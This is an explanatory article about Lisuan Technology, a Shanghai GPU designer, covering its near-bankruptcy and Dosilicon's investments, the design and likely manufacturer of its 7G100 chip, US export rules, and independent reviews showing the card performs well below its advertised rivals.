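# Lisuan Technology: a Shanghai GPU designer and China's effort to replace Nvidia

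## The founders, the near-bankruptcy of 2024 and Dosilicon's investment

Lisuan Technology (砺算科技) is a Shanghai company that designs graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once to draw images or run AI models. It showed its first chip, the 7G100, in July 2025 and began selling a gaming card built on that chip in June 2026. In 2024 it had nearly run out of money. The memory-chip company Dosilicon (东芯股份), now its largest shareholder, supplied most of the cash that kept it in business.

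Lisuan is a fabless company, meaning that it designs chips and pays another company, a foundry, to manufacture them. Foundries label each generation of their manufacturing process with a size, such as 7 nm or 6 nm. A lower number generally means more transistors in the same area, but it no longer measures any part of the chip. Lisuan's chip uses a 6 nm process. A GPU also needs a driver, the software that translates a program's requests into instructions for that chip. A fast chip with a poor driver may run a game slowly or not at all.

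Two American companies, Nvidia and AMD, dominate the graphics card market. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and it also controls exports of manufacturing tools and some foundry services. Chinese buyers who cannot rely on Nvidia have reason to try domestic chips, and Chinese investors have reason to fund their development.

### The founders and the founding date

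Lisuan's three founders are Xuan Yifang, Kong Dehai and Niu I-Sing. All three worked at S3, according to Wu and Zhai (2025) in *砥砺算芯，不负时代*, a note from the broker China Post Securities. S3 was a Silicon Valley graphics company that started in 1989 and released its 86C911 chip 18 months later. The chip drew two-dimensional images, such as windows and text, in place of the computer's main processor. Wu and Zhai say S3's share of the graphics market peaked above 90%, but they give no source. They also do not say when the founders worked there, which matters because GPUs changed a great deal after S3's best period.

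Dosilicon's *关于对外投资的公告* (2024), the stock-exchange announcement of its first investment, is the most detailed record of the company's origins. It lists Xuan as president, Kong as co-chief executive and Niu as chief technology officer, all since August 2021. According to the announcement, the founders registered a parent company, Nanjing Lisuan, on 11 August 2021 and its subsidiary Lisuan Technology (Shanghai), in which Dosilicon holds shares, on 26 April 2022, which is why some accounts date Lisuan to 2021 and others to April 2022. The business itself dates from August 2021, the date given on Lisuan's own website, as quoted in a broker's note, *拟投资进军国产GPU，存算联一体化再进一步* (2024).

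Venture capital paid for part of the early work. By August 2024 the founders' partnership held 44.2% of the Nanjing parent, and two partnerships with similar names held another 40.8%. Twelve outside investors, including funds run by the venture firms Datai and Jiangmen, held the remaining 15%. The announcement lists their stakes but not when they invested or how much.

### Out of money before the first chip

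A GPU designer spends money for years before it has anything to sell. It needs hardware and driver engineers, licences for chip-design software, and ready-made circuit blocks that connect the chip to memory and the rest of the computer. The next large expense is the tape-out, when the designer sends the finished design to a foundry for a first production run. The foundry makes a set of masks, the stencils used to project the circuit onto silicon, and the designer pays for them before anyone knows whether the chip works. If the chip has a serious flaw, the designer has to pay for new masks.

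Lisuan had planned to launch its chip in 2023 but missed the date for lack of funds. In May 2024 Dosilicon disclosed that it was considering an investment. Its *关于筹划对外投资的补充公告* (2024) reported that Lisuan had completed the architecture, the logic design and most of the physical layout, but was still fitting the interface blocks and running final checks. The new money would allow Lisuan to tape out the chip, though Dosilicon warned that Lisuan would still need outside finance until the product sold.

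Dosilicon published pro forma accounts for Lisuan with the deal in August, drawn up as if the Nanjing parent had already moved its whole business into the Shanghai company. The accounts show that Lisuan lost 145 million yuan in 2023 and another 98 million in the first half of 2024, with no revenue in either period. Research and development cost 119 million yuan in 2023, about four-fifths of the operating loss. At the end of June 2024, Lisuan had assets of 34 million yuan and debts of 182 million. The auditor drew attention to a material uncertainty over whether the company could continue in business.

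### The rescue of August 2024

On 19 August 2024 Dosilicon signed an agreement to invest 200 million yuan in the Shanghai company. Five other investors joined on the same terms, bringing the total to 328 million yuan (about US$46 million). Dosilicon's *关于对外投资的进展公告* (2024), a progress report from December, lists them as two funds, Daohe Yuanxin (50 million yuan) and Luanque Hetian (30 million), and three individuals, Chen Xiaorong (30 million), Ju Wei (10 million) and Xu He (8 million).

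The investors paid a low price, valuing the Shanghai company at 200 million yuan before the deal. Ownership of a Chinese limited company follows its registered capital, so each yuan of that capital works much like a share. The company had 5 million such units, which valued each at 40 yuan. Dosilicon bought 5 million new units, or 37.88% of the enlarged company. Together, the rescuers put in 328 million yuan, which brought the company's value to about 528 million, and received 62% of Lisuan. The early venture investors' 15% of the parent was worth about 30 million yuan at the agreed price.

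Before paying anything, Dosilicon required the Nanjing parent to transfer its equipment, intellectual property, technical files, staff, contracts and specified debts to the Shanghai company. Nanjing Lisuan thus became a holding company for the founders and early investors. Dosilicon paid the first 100 million yuan on 27 September 2024 and the second in December.

Dosilicon invested in Lisuan despite losing money itself. Its *关于2024年度利润分配预案的公告* (2025) records a net loss of 167 million yuan for 2024, less than it committed to Lisuan. Graphics chips need DRAM, the working memory that Dosilicon designs, and the company said it expected the two engineering teams to help each other. It was also trying to expand from memory into computing and wireless chips.

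### The 2025 round and its two valuations

The rescue money paid for a working chip. Dosilicon's *关于对外投资的进展公告* (2025) relayed a notice from Lisuan that it had received its first packaged chips on 24 May 2025 and that their main functions worked as expected in tests the next day. By then most of the cash was gone. At the end of July 2025, Lisuan had total assets of 34 million yuan, almost the same as before the rescue, and its debts exceeded its assets by 86 million yuan.

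Lisuan raised money again five weeks after the July launch. Dosilicon's *关于对外投资暨关联交易的公告* (2025) describes a round of about 500 million yuan (US$70 million), of which Dosilicon would pay 211 million. The other investors included the cable and telecommunications group Hengtong and funds managed by Daohe. The investors valued Lisuan at 3.5 billion yuan before the new money, 6.6 times the 528 million yuan of a year earlier and close to a hired appraiser's estimate of 3.55 billion, which was based on market comparisons. The price per unit rose from 40 yuan to 259.95 yuan.

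Reports of the valuation after this round differ. *国产GPU的又一把火* (2025), an article from the electronics trade publication eefocus, put it above 4 billion yuan, while other reports gave 4.21 billion. The announcement gives only the pre-investment valuation of 3.5 billion yuan, but its unit counts account for both figures. Adding the 500 million yuan of cash invested gives 4.0 billion. The round also created units for a staff shareholding scheme, equal to 5% of the enlarged company and priced above 1 yuan but below the investors' 259.95 yuan per unit. Valuing all 16.2 million units at the investors' price gives about 4.21 billion yuan. The higher figure follows the usual definition of a post-investment valuation, but it prices the staff's units at more than the staff would pay.

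A small financing from three individuals diluted Dosilicon's stake from 37.88% to 37.14% before it fell to 35.87%. Press accounts also omitted this intermediate step.

| Shareholder | After the 2024 rescue | Before the 2025 round | Planned after the 2025 round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dosilicon | 37.88% | 37.14% | 35.87% |
| Nanjing Lisuan (founders and early investors) | 37.88% | 37.14% | 30.87% |
| Other existing investors | 24.24% | 25.73% | 21.39% |
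| Other buyers in the 2025 round | – | – | 6.88% |
| Staff scheme | – | – | 5.00% |

The last column was provisional because the list of buyers was not final. Some existing investors were also buying, and their new units are included in the row for other buyers. Dosilicon put the investment to its shareholders on 16 September 2025, and they rejected nothing on the agenda (*2025年第二次临时股东会决议公告*, 2025).

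### Who controls Lisuan

Dosilicon is Lisuan's largest shareholder but does not control it, although some accounts call it the parent company. Under the terms of both rounds, the founders' side appoints four of the seven directors, Dosilicon two and the other investors one. The board appoints the general manager, who leads the management team. The founders have also signed an agreement to vote together, and Xuan's view prevails if they disagree, so Dosilicon's 2024 announcement names Xuan as the person in actual control.

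Dosilicon can follow Lisuan's finances closely. It chooses Lisuan's finance chief, and one of its two directors on the Lisuan board is Sun Xin, Dosilicon's own chief financial officer. Sun's appointment to the board made Lisuan a related party under Shanghai's listing rules, so Dosilicon's independent directors reviewed the 2025 investment separately.

The founders' control depends more on these agreements than on their capital. If ownership of the Nanjing parent has not changed since August 2024, their partnership's indirect share of Lisuan fell to about 14% after the 2025 round.

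### Lisuan's losses in Dosilicon's accounts

Dosilicon has influence over Lisuan but not control, so it accounts for its stake using the equity method. It leaves Lisuan's sales, assets and debts out of its own totals. Each quarter it records its share of Lisuan's profit or loss as a single line of investment income and adjusts the book value of its stake by the same amount. If Lisuan loses 100 yuan, a 35.87% owner records a loss of about 36 yuan, although no cash leaves its account. The owner normally stops recording losses once they have reduced the book value of its stake to zero.

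Lisuan's own figures, from Dosilicon's two investment announcements, are as follows.

| Period | Revenue | Net loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 (pro forma, audited) | 0 | 145 million yuan |
| 2024 (audited) | 0 | 210 million yuan |
| January–July 2025 (unaudited) | 0 | 155 million yuan |

The evidence for later periods is indirect. Dosilicon's *2026年第一季度报告* (2026) gives its share of Lisuan's first-quarter loss as about 21 million yuan. Zhang (2026), in *东芯股份拟投近7亿元布局存算联融合芯片 上半年营收增逾3倍扭亏为盈* for the business newspaper *National Business Daily*, reported a share of 41.59 million yuan for the first half. Dividing by 35.87% suggests Lisuan lost roughly 116 million yuan in those six months, assuming Dosilicon held that stake throughout and made no other adjustments. That is about 19 million yuan a month, compared with 22 million in early 2025 and 17 million in 2024, so production and a retail launch had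 not yet changed the rate of loss much. The gaming card went on sale in the last month of the half-year, and the equity method would in any case keep Lisuan's sales out of Dosilicon's revenue.

### The share price and Dosilicon's recovery

The 7G100 affected Dosilicon's share price far more than its accounts. The shares had traded as low as 14.14 yuan in the year to late August 2025, and Wu and Zhai recorded a high of 103.99. Most of the rise came after the chip's unveiling. According to eefocus, the shares rose more than 200% from the end of July, taking Dosilicon's market value above 50 billion yuan. From the year's low to the price in Wu and Zhai's note, that value grew by about 38 billion yuan, nine times the value that investors in the 2025 round put on the whole of Lisuan. Dosilicon owned little more than a third of Lisuan. A recovery in memory prices may explain some of the gain, but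 Dosilicon was still making losses.

In a September 2025 notice on share-trading risks, Dosilicon (2025) cautioned investors that its results had not changed in line with its share price. It said Lisuan had sent samples to some customers but had no revenue yet. It also said the chip was meant for uses such as personal computers, design work and cloud gaming, not for the computing clusters that run large AI models.

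Dosilicon became profitable in 2026 because memory prices rose, driven by demand from AI data centres and foreign manufacturers' withdrawal from older types of memory. Zhang reports a first-half profit of 659 million yuan, after a loss of 111 million a year before. Profit for the first nine months was 1.489 billion yuan on revenue of 3.292 billion, according to the financial news service Wallstreetcn's *东芯股份：前三季度归母净利润14.89亿元，同比扭亏为盈*. Dosilicon can now easily absorb its share of Lisuan's losses, which equalled about 6% of Dosilicon's profit in the first half.

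That gives Lisuan a shareholder that could pay for another chip but is not obliged to. The 2025 round is Lisuan's last known funding. Dosilicon has announced a plan to list shares in Hong Kong. In August 2026 its board approved 682 million yuan for a low-power chip that combines memory, wireless and computing for household and industrial devices. That project is separate from Lisuan, and its budget exceeds the 411 million yuan that Dosilicon committed to Lisuan across both rounds.

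## How the 7G100 is designed and who manufactures it

Lisuan says the 7G100 is entirely "self-developed". It calls the design TrueGPU and the first version Tiantu. Tom's Hardware reported in *China advances toward tech independence* that "self-developed" means Lisuan's engineers created the instruction set (the list of basic operations a chip recognises), the compute cores (the circuits that carry out those operations) and the software stack. The software stack includes the driver and a compiler, which turns a game's drawing code into operations from the instruction set.

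### The claim of a self-developed architecture

A GPU designer can avoid much of this work by licensing finished graphics cores from a firm such as Britain's Imagination Technologies and building the rest of the chip around them. Vorobyov (2026), in *Обзор китайского видеоускорителя Lisuan LX 7G100 (12 ГБ)*, a review for a Russian hardware site, writes that Chinese companies had no graphics designs of their own and licensed Imagination's. Licensing saves years, but the designer then depends on the licensor for improvements and could lose access if a government blocked the deal.

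Chinese coverage of Lisuan presents independence from such licences as the main achievement, but accounts differ on its extent. Xuehua (2026), in *砺算科技LX7G100显卡零售版将开售 售价2688元*, writes that Lisuan relied on no foreign company's GPU designs. Zhong (2026), in *砺算 LX 7G100 国产显卡创始版今晚再次开售*, relays the broader claim that the chip depends on no outside technology licence. The narrower claim is easier to believe, since designers commonly buy a chip's interface blocks ready-made.

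Outside evidence for either version is thin. The founders' years at S3 make Lisuan's claim plausible, and Vorobyov calls the architecture fully Lisuan's own, but running games on a card does not reveal who designed its instruction set. TrendForce's *China's Lisuan to Launch 6nm Gaming GPU on March 12* (2026) cites a writer on the investor forum Xueqiu, who says that even Moore Threads and Cambricon, two larger Chinese chip designers, have not developed everything in-house from the instruction set to the compute core. That is doubtful for Cambricon, whose founders published an instruction set for AI chips in 2016. Without a public instruction manual, driver code that outsiders can read, or a laboratory's comparison of the chip's circuits with Imagination's, the claim rests mainly on Lisuan's word.

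### Features, and the absence of ray tracing

At the launch, Lisuan said the chip could handle up to 48 tasks at once. A GPU often has drawing, calculation and video jobs queued at the same time, and running them one by one leaves some of its cores idle. iFixit lists 48 compute units, the blocks that group the chip's arithmetic circuits, so Lisuan's figure may mean one task per block.

Lisuan also advertises out-of-order processing of triangles, the shapes that make up a game's scenes. A GPU normally has to follow the order in which a game sends them, because a later triangle may cover an earlier one or blend with it. Where the order does not affect the picture, the chip can start with whichever triangle is ready. Lisuan claims this improves efficiency by 50%, but only in certain scenes. It also claims that arranging data in blocks improves memory efficiency by 40%. Notebookcheck's *Lisuan's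 6 nm domestic GPUs rival RTX 4060 performance* repeats the 50% figure as a claim, and neither it nor Tom's Hardware describes a test behind these percentages.

NRSS is Lisuan's upscaler, which lets the GPU draw each frame at a low resolution and then enlarge it. This takes less work than drawing every pixel. Nvidia's DLSS and AMD's FSR do the same job. Campbell noted in *Lisuan Tech showcases 6nm "eXtreme" 7G100 GPU with DX12 support* that Lisuan showed no comparisons of image quality at the launch, and that nobody outside Lisuan yet knew whether NRSS used AI.

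For data centres, the chip can support up to 16 virtual machines, so 16 people can run remote desktops on one card. It uses SR-IOV, a standard that makes one device appear to the computer as several. An even split of a 24 GB card would give each user 1.5 GB, enough for office work or simple drawings but little for a modern game.

The 7G100 has no ray-tracing hardware. Ray tracing calculates shadows and reflections by following rays of light through a scene, and current Nvidia and AMD cards have dedicated circuits for it. The 7G100 supports DirectX 12, Microsoft's graphics standard for Windows games, but without ray-tracing circuits it does not meet the fuller DirectX 12 Ultimate standard. According to Notebookcheck, Lisuan plans to add ray tracing only in future generations.

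### Where the headline figures come from

Lisuan advertises "up to 24 TFLOPS", or 24 trillion calculations per second on 32-bit numbers. The figure follows from the number of arithmetic units and the clock speed. iFixit gives 6,144 units, and HardverFokusz.hu's *Tesztelték a kínai Lisuan Tech LX 7G100 kártyáját* (2026), which summarises a test by the German magazine PC Games Hardware, gives a clock of 2,000 MHz, or 2 billion cycles per second. In each cycle a unit can multiply two numbers and add a third, which counts as two operations:

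6,144 units × 2 operations × 2.0 billion cycles = 24.6 trillion operations per second

Memory bandwidth depends on how many data lines connect the chip to its memory and how fast each one runs. The 7G100 has 192 lines. Technical City's *Lisuan Tech LX PRO* lists the memory clock as 2.25 GHz, and GDDR6, the type of memory on the card, moves eight bits per line in each of those cycles, or 18 gigabits per second. Dividing by eight converts bits to bytes:

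192 lines × 18 gigabits ÷ 8 = 432 gigabytes per second

TrendForce gives 384 GB/s instead. Slower memory, at 16 gigabits per line, would produce exactly that number. The writer may also have confused bandwidth with the texture rate, which happens to be 384 as well. Textures are the images that a game wraps around its objects, and a texel is one point in such an image. The chip has 192 texture units, each of which handles one texel per cycle:

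192 units × 2.0 billion cycles = 384 billion texels per second

The same calculation for the 96 units that write finished pixels gives 192 billion pixels per second. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese GPU-maker Lisuan flaunts new design details*, Lisuan lists both rates for its server card, which imply a clock speed of 2.0 GHz, the same as that later reported for the gaming card. As of March 2026, Lisuan had not published clock speeds for its professional cards.

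All these numbers are theoretical maximums. A chip reaches them only if every unit has data to work on in every cycle, which rarely happens in games. TweakTown's *China's Lisuan LX 7G100 packs 24.6 TFLOPS* (2026) reports that figure alongside gaming performance one-third that of Nvidia's RTX 5060.

### The cards and their names

The name 7G100 refers both to the chip and to the gaming card now on sale. "7G" sounds like the Chinese word for miracle (TechPowerUp, 2025). At the 2025 launch, Lisuan presented a 12 GB gaming card, the 7G106, and a 24 GB professional card, the 7G105, which also had ECC to detect and correct memory errors. Both cards had the same peak speed.

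In March 2026, Lisuan put its products under the LX brand, short for Lisuan eXtreme. Tom's Hardware's *China firm Lisuan's homegrown 6nm G100 series GPUs announced* still called the gaming card the LX 7G106, but Lisuan's website used LX 7G100. Lisuan also removed the name 7G105 from the site and listed three professional cards in its place.

| Card | Memory | Intended use | 2025 name |
|---|---|---|---|
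| LX 7G100 | 12 GB | Gaming | 7G106 |
| LX Max | 12 GB | General workstations | – |
| LX Pro | 24 GB | Design workstations | Probably 7G105 |
| LX Ultra | 24 GB with ECC | Servers | Probably 7G105 |

The LX Ultra is the closest match for the original 7G105 because it is the only card listed with ECC. It is also the only card listed with the 16-way split on the 2026 product page, although the 2025 specifications listed that feature for the gaming card too.

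### From the first chips to retail sale

Lisuan switched on its first packaged chips in May 2025 and launched the product on 26 July, according to Notebookcheck, though iFixit gives 16 July. It planned to send out samples in August and start mass production in September. In December, Gao and Hsiao reported in *Chinese GPU provider Lisuan Technology begins shipping self-developed 7G100 GPU* that deliveries had begun. TrendForce, citing the Chinese site MyDrivers, says some customers had received limited quantities. By March 2026, when Lisuan showed the LX cards at the AWE electronics exhibition, it was saying they were in mass production. It announced a retail launch for 18 June.

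Some buyers got the card earlier. Promotional text on China.com, *京东618独家首发 砺算首款显卡5月20日开启预约* (2026), announced a limited first sale on the shopping site JD.com on 22 May. Another promotional article, CNFOL's *京东618独家开售砺算LX 7G100第二批创始版显卡 全自研GPU加速走向大众市场* (2026), describes the cards sold on 18 June as a second batch. Both batches were a Founders Edition that carried Xuan Yifang's signature and cost 3,299 yuan. JD.com also began offering the LX Pro and LX Ultra to businesses on 18 June. The plain retail version of the gaming card followed on 17 July at 2,688 yuan.

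CNFOL's article reports more than 30,000 reservations and an instant sell-out but does not give the number of cards. Xuehua also notes that Lisuan had not disclosed its stock for the July sale. The sell-out is therefore weak evidence of how many chips the foundry is producing.

### TSMC or SMIC

Two possible manufacturers of the 7G100 are Taiwan's TSMC, the world's largest foundry, which calls its 6 nm process N6, and Shanghai-based SMIC, the largest foundry in mainland China. The sales articles by CNFOL and Zhong give the process as 6 nm but don't name a manufacturer. In *东芯股份 (688110)*, a broker report on Dosilicon, Yang, Yuan and Li (2025) name SMIC and Taiwan's Powerchip as the main foundries for Dosilicon's own memory chips, but don't name one for the 7G100.

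Most of the specialist press names TSMC as the 7G100's manufacturer. Tom's Hardware, Notebookcheck and TechPowerUp did so at the launch, and TrendForce, iFixit and HardverFokusz.hu have done so since. These reports are less independent than their number suggests, because Tom's Hardware and Notebookcheck both drew on the Chinese site ITHome, TrendForce repeated MyDrivers, and Gao and Hsiao credit the Chinese outlet Jiemian News. None of them cites a contract, a statement from TSMC or an examination of the chip.

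The launch reports in Tom's Hardware and TechPowerUp also mislabel the process as "6 nm DUV". DUV, or deep ultraviolet, is the older kind of light that foundries use to print circuits. TSMC's N6 uses the newer extreme ultraviolet, or EUV, for some layers. A DUV-only process would fit SMIC better, because export controls have kept EUV machines out of China. The error does not show that SMIC makes the chip, but it suggests that the writers lacked detailed information about the process.

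The case for SMIC is even weaker. Campbell wrote in 2025 that SMIC had "likely" made the chip, but gave no reason. A reader's comment at Tom's Hardware repeats a rumour that TSMC makes the chip and that Lisuan kept its size and performance low enough to satisfy US rules. TSMC is the more probable manufacturer, but nobody has publicly confirmed this. A laboratory could probably identify the manufacturer by opening the chip and measuring its smallest features.

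### Whether US rules would allow TSMC to make it

US export law applies to TSMC because the company uses American equipment and software. Under the foreign direct product rule, the US Commerce Department can require an export licence for certain chips made abroad with such tools.

The first test is performance. Since October 2023 the department has scored chips by total processing performance: trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. If a chip handles several number formats, the highest score counts. For the 7G100's 32-bit arithmetic the result is

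24.6 × 32 ≈ 786

The October 2023 thresholds begin at 1,600, but below 4,800 they apply only to chips that pack that performance into a small area. On the published figures, the 7G100 scores 786, well under the limit. iFixit says the chip also handles 16-bit and 8-bit numbers, but Lisuan's published specifications do not give speeds for them. If it processes 16-bit numbers twice as fast as 32-bit numbers and 8-bit numbers four times as fast, as many GPUs do, the score stays the same. To reach 1,600, it would need to perform 200 trillion 8-bit operations per second, about eight times its 32-bit rate. That would normally require dedicated AI circuits, which Lisuan has not advertised.

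A foundry may still need a licence to make a chip with a low score. In October 2024 investigators found a TSMC-made chip in an AI processor from Huawei, a Chinese company that TSMC may not supply. In January 2025 the Commerce Department barred foundries from simply trusting a customer's description of its chip. Unless the designer is on the department's approved list or otherwise authorised, the foundry must presume that any logic chip made at 16/14 nm or below is a restricted data-centre chip that needs a licence. Chinese designers do not qualify for the general authorisation, so the presumption would cover a 6 nm chip for Lisuan.

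The foundry can overcome the presumption by showing that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. It must either package the chip itself, outside China and other arms-embargoed countries, or have a packaging company approved by the department package it and confirm the count. The limit for approved packagers rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029 for chips without high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory used in large AI processors.

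The specifications reported by Tom's Hardware and Notebookcheck do not include a transistor count. Nvidia's GA104, the chip in its RTX 3070 Ti card, has the same number of arithmetic units (6,144), texture units (192) and pixel units (96) as the 7G100, and it contains 17.4 billion transistors. The two designs may have little else in common, and the GA104 includes ray-tracing and AI circuits that take up extra space, but it would be surprising if the 7G100 had more than 30 billion transistors. TSMC could probably make it without a licence under this rule, provided that an eligible company packaged it. The packaging company's identity is not public. The rule was already in force when Lisuan received its first packaged chips in May 2025.

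The department can also block a particular customer by putting it on the Entity List. In October 2023 it added the Chinese GPU designers Moore Threads and Biren, on terms that require foreign foundries to get a licence before supplying them. Lisuan was not added then, and TrendForce's account of its supply problems in March 2026 does not mention a later listing.

Reuters reported in November 2024 that the department had also sent TSMC a letter ordering it to stop shipping Chinese customers certain chips of 7 nm and below that are used in AI accelerators and GPUs. The letter is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it would cover a graphics chip as modest as the 7G100 or how it interacts with the January 2025 rule.

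### Supply and the meaning of "domestic"

If TSMC makes the 7G100, Lisuan has access to a process that other companies have used in large volumes for years. But its supply would depend on the US government, which could tighten the rules or list Lisuan with immediate effect. The transistor limit would also restrict the next chip. Doubling every unit in the 7G100 would give a performance score of about 1,573, still below 1,600, but would require about 35 billion transistors, based on the GA104 comparison.

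If SMIC made its chips, Lisuan would not need a Taiwanese foundry's cooperation, but it would probably get fewer chips at a higher cost. SMIC has been on the Entity List since 2020. Without EUV machines, it has to print the finest layers in several passes, which takes longer and creates more chances for defects. Lisuan would also compete with Huawei for SMIC's limited output. If TSMC stopped deliveries, Lisuan could not switch to SMIC quickly. Each foundry has its own layout rules, so engineers would have to redo the physical design and Lisuan would have to pay for new masks.

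Whether the 7G100 counts as domestic also depends on its foundry. CNFOL's article describes a workstation with a Hygon processor, a Lisuan GPU and the Kylin operating system as fully domestic. Notebookcheck calls the 7G100 "domestically produced" in the same article that names TSMC as its manufacturer. If TSMC does make the chip, it is Chinese-designed but not Chinese-made. Even a chip made by SMIC would need GDDR6 memory, and South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix and America's Micron have long dominated that market. Dosilicon could not supply GDDR6 in 2025, because the working-memory products that Yang and colleagues list for it are all older or low-power types.

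## Claimed performance, independent tests and the drivers

In 2025 Lisuan presented the 7G100 as a rival to Nvidia's RTX 4060, a mid-priced gaming card released in 2023. Most reviewers who tested the retail card in 2026 found it far slower. The card came closest to its rivals in prepared benchmark scenes, the source of most of Lisuan's early evidence.

### Lisuan's scores from 2025

Lisuan supplied all three benchmark scores that supported the comparison with the RTX 4060. Two were from 3DMark, whose tests draw a fixed scene and turn the frame rate into a score. The chip scored 26,800 in Fire Strike, a 2013 test that uses the older DirectX 11 standard at 1080p (1,920 × 1,080 pixels). It scored about 2,260 in Steel Nomad, a 2024 test that uses DirectX 12 at 4K, with four times as many pixels and no ray tracing. An RTX 4060 scores roughly the same on both tests.

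The third score was 111,290 in Geekbench's OpenCL test. OpenCL is a standard for running general calculations on a GPU, and the test times jobs such as image processing, without drawing game scenes. Tom's Hardware's *Lisuan G100 GPU shows promise, at least in OpenCL* put the result about 10% ahead of the RTX 4060 and 10% behind the newer RTX 5060.

A much worse OpenCL score had appeared in June 2025. It was 15,524, about the level of a card from 2012. The entry listed only 32 of the chip's 48 compute units and a clock speed of 300 MHz, against 2,000 MHz on the finished card. If those readings were right, the chip was running at a tenth of its eventual theoretical speed:

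(32 ÷ 48) × (300 ÷ 2,000) = 0.10

The June score was 14% of the later one. The inactive units and low clock are enough to explain the gap, so the June score is a poor guide to the finished card's performance.

At the July launch Lisuan also showed two Chinese games, *Black Myth: Wukong* and *Wuchang: Fallen Feathers*, running at 4K at more than 70 frames per second (fps). Judging by later tests, the card probably reached that speed by upscaling from a lower resolution, or by frame generation, which inserts estimated frames between the drawn ones.

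### Tests of the retail card

The YouTube channel Chaowanke (潮玩客) published the first independent review in May 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's new homegrown gaming GPU flops in performance and price*, the reviewer used AMD's Ryzen 7 9800X3D, a fast gaming processor, and 32 GB of memory so that the rest of the computer would not limit the card's performance. The reviewer tested 13 games at settings from low to high, with frame generation and AMD's FSR 3 upscaler turned on where supported.

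PC Gamer's *The latest 100% Chinese-made GPU may still lag behind an RTX 3060* reports that the card came close to its rivals only in 3DMark. In *Shadow of the Tomb Raider*, a 2018 game, it averaged 71 fps at 1080p and medium settings, while AMD's RX 6600 XT averaged 159. The Lisuan card's "1% low", a measure of its slowest frames, was 46 fps. Digital Citizen's *Lisuan's 7G100 gaming GPU launches in China* reports a similar gap in *Cyberpunk 2077* at 1080p, with 88 fps against 220. It also puts the card's 3DMark results nearer to an RTX 3060 than to the RTX 4060, so even in its best tests the card scored lower than Lisuan's figures had suggested.

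A second Chinese reviewer got better results, with the card averaging 65% of the RTX 3060's performance, according to Notebookcheck. This is probably the 18-game test that Xuehua mentions, which also put the card at about two-thirds of an RTX 3060. In August, Vorobyov called a Founders Edition card comparable to the RTX 3060.

The two German reviews of September 2026 were much harsher. The magazine PC Games Hardware found the card 5% faster than AMD's RX 580 and 23% faster than Nvidia's GTX 1060, according to HardverFokusz.hu. It was 35% slower than the RTX 2060, and *China's ultimate gaming GPU hits a performance wall* (Liu, 2026) gives the same figure. TweakTown also gives the comparison with the RTX 5060. The table converts these results to a single scale.

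| Card | Year of release | Speed in games (LX 7G100 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| GTX 1060 | 2016 | 81 |
| RX 580 | 2017 | 95 |
| LX 7G100 | 2026 | 100 |
| RTX 2060 | 2019 | 154 |
| RTX 3060 | 2021 | About 200 |
| RTX 4060 | 2023 | More than 220 |
| RTX 5060 | 2025 | About 300 |

The other German review, ComputerBase's *Lisuan Extreme LX7G100 Founders Edition im Test*, used a card that the site had imported with help from its readers. The reviewer, Andermahr, tested it in 23 games at 1080p without ray tracing and included an older GTX 1060 for comparison. He calls the card "really bad" in his headline and describes an installer in Chinese, a driver menu with few functions, and "errors and problems without end".

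### Why the reviews disagree

The results range from half the speed of an RTX 3060 to rough equality with it. In Chaowanke's tests, the Lisuan card reached 45% of the RX 6600 XT's frame rate in *Shadow of the Tomb Raider* and 40% in *Cyberpunk 2077*. The RX 6600 XT is about as fast as an RTX 3060, so these results belong at the lower end of the range. Two games are too few to establish an average, but the results are closer to PC Games Hardware's than to Vorobyov's.

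Old drivers probably don't explain the low German results. Chaowanke tested the card before Lisuan's first driver update, and Lisuan had released three by the time of the German reviews. Unless the German sites installed old versions, they should have measured the card's best performance to date.

The choice of tests probably matters more. Vorobyov ran synthetic benchmarks as well as games, and Chaowanke also found the card close to an RTX 3060 in 3DMark. A verdict that includes such tests will be more favourable than one based on games alone. Vorobyov's wording is also loose. He puts the card an order of magnitude above the MTT S80, an earlier Chinese card that he rates no higher than a GTX 1650. An RTX 3060 is only two to three times as fast as a GTX 1650, so the two statements can't both be literally true.

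The age of the games may also have affected the results. Most of Andermahr's 23 games came out on PC in 2025 or 2026, while Chaowanke's list included several older ones. A small driver team is likely to start with games that many people already play, so a review of mostly new releases would include more games that the team hasn't worked on yet.

Reviewers also have to decide how to treat games that don't start. In June 2026 Lisuan listed seven such games, and five are in Andermahr's selection: *Battlefield 6*, *Death Stranding 2*, *Indiana Jones and the Great Circle*, *The Last of Us Part II* and *Warhammer 40,000: Space Marine 2*. Lisuan may have fixed some of them by September. For example, a card that reaches 60% of a rival's speed in 18 games and cannot start another five averages 60% if the reviewer leaves the five out and 47% if they count as zero. Most reviewers leave out games that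 don't start, so a published average can overstate the performance of a card with poor compatibility.

Upscaling and frame generation, both of which Lisuan recommends for its card, make frame rates from different reviews even harder to compare. A figure of 88 fps in *Cyberpunk 2077* may include many frames that the card did not draw from the game's own data, and a reviewer who turns both features off will report a much lower number for the same card.

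### How a higher peak can give fewer frames

In PC Games Hardware's tests, the LX 7G100 delivered less than half the frame rate of the RTX 4060, even though its main specifications are about 1.6 times as high. Its theoretical peak is 24.6 TFLOPS against about 15 for the Nvidia card, and its memory bandwidth is 432 GB/s against 272. It therefore produced little more than a quarter as many frames per theoretical TFLOPS. Lisuan's card is 5% faster than the RX 580, with about four times the theoretical peak.

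Nvidia's RTX 3070 Ti has the same number of arithmetic units as Lisuan's GPU and similar peak performance, yet it is faster than the RTX 4060, so the number of units is not what limits Lisuan's GPU. Something must be leaving its units idle much of the time or giving them unnecessary work, and the driver can do either in several ways.

A modern game contains thousands of shaders, small programs that calculate things like the colour of each point on a surface. The game supplies them in a general form, and the driver compiles them into the chip's own instructions. A weak compiler may use more instructions than necessary, or reserve so much of the chip's fast internal storage for each program that fewer can run at once, which can leave the arithmetic units idle. Compiling also takes time, so the picture freezes for a moment if the driver does it during play.

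The driver also schedules work. It translates the game's commands, passes them to the chip and makes sure a job does not start before the data it needs is ready. A driver that adds unnecessary waits delays jobs that could run together. If the driver is slow, the GPU sits idle until the computer's main processor has prepared the next batch. DirectX 12 leaves more of this work to the game than DirectX 11 does, so a card can perform quite differently in the same game depending on which version is used.

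The driver's other main job is managing memory. It should keep frequently used textures in the card's own memory, because fetching them from the computer's main memory is many times slower. Lisuan advises owners to turn on Resizable BAR, a setting that lets the processor access all of the card's memory at once instead of through a small window.

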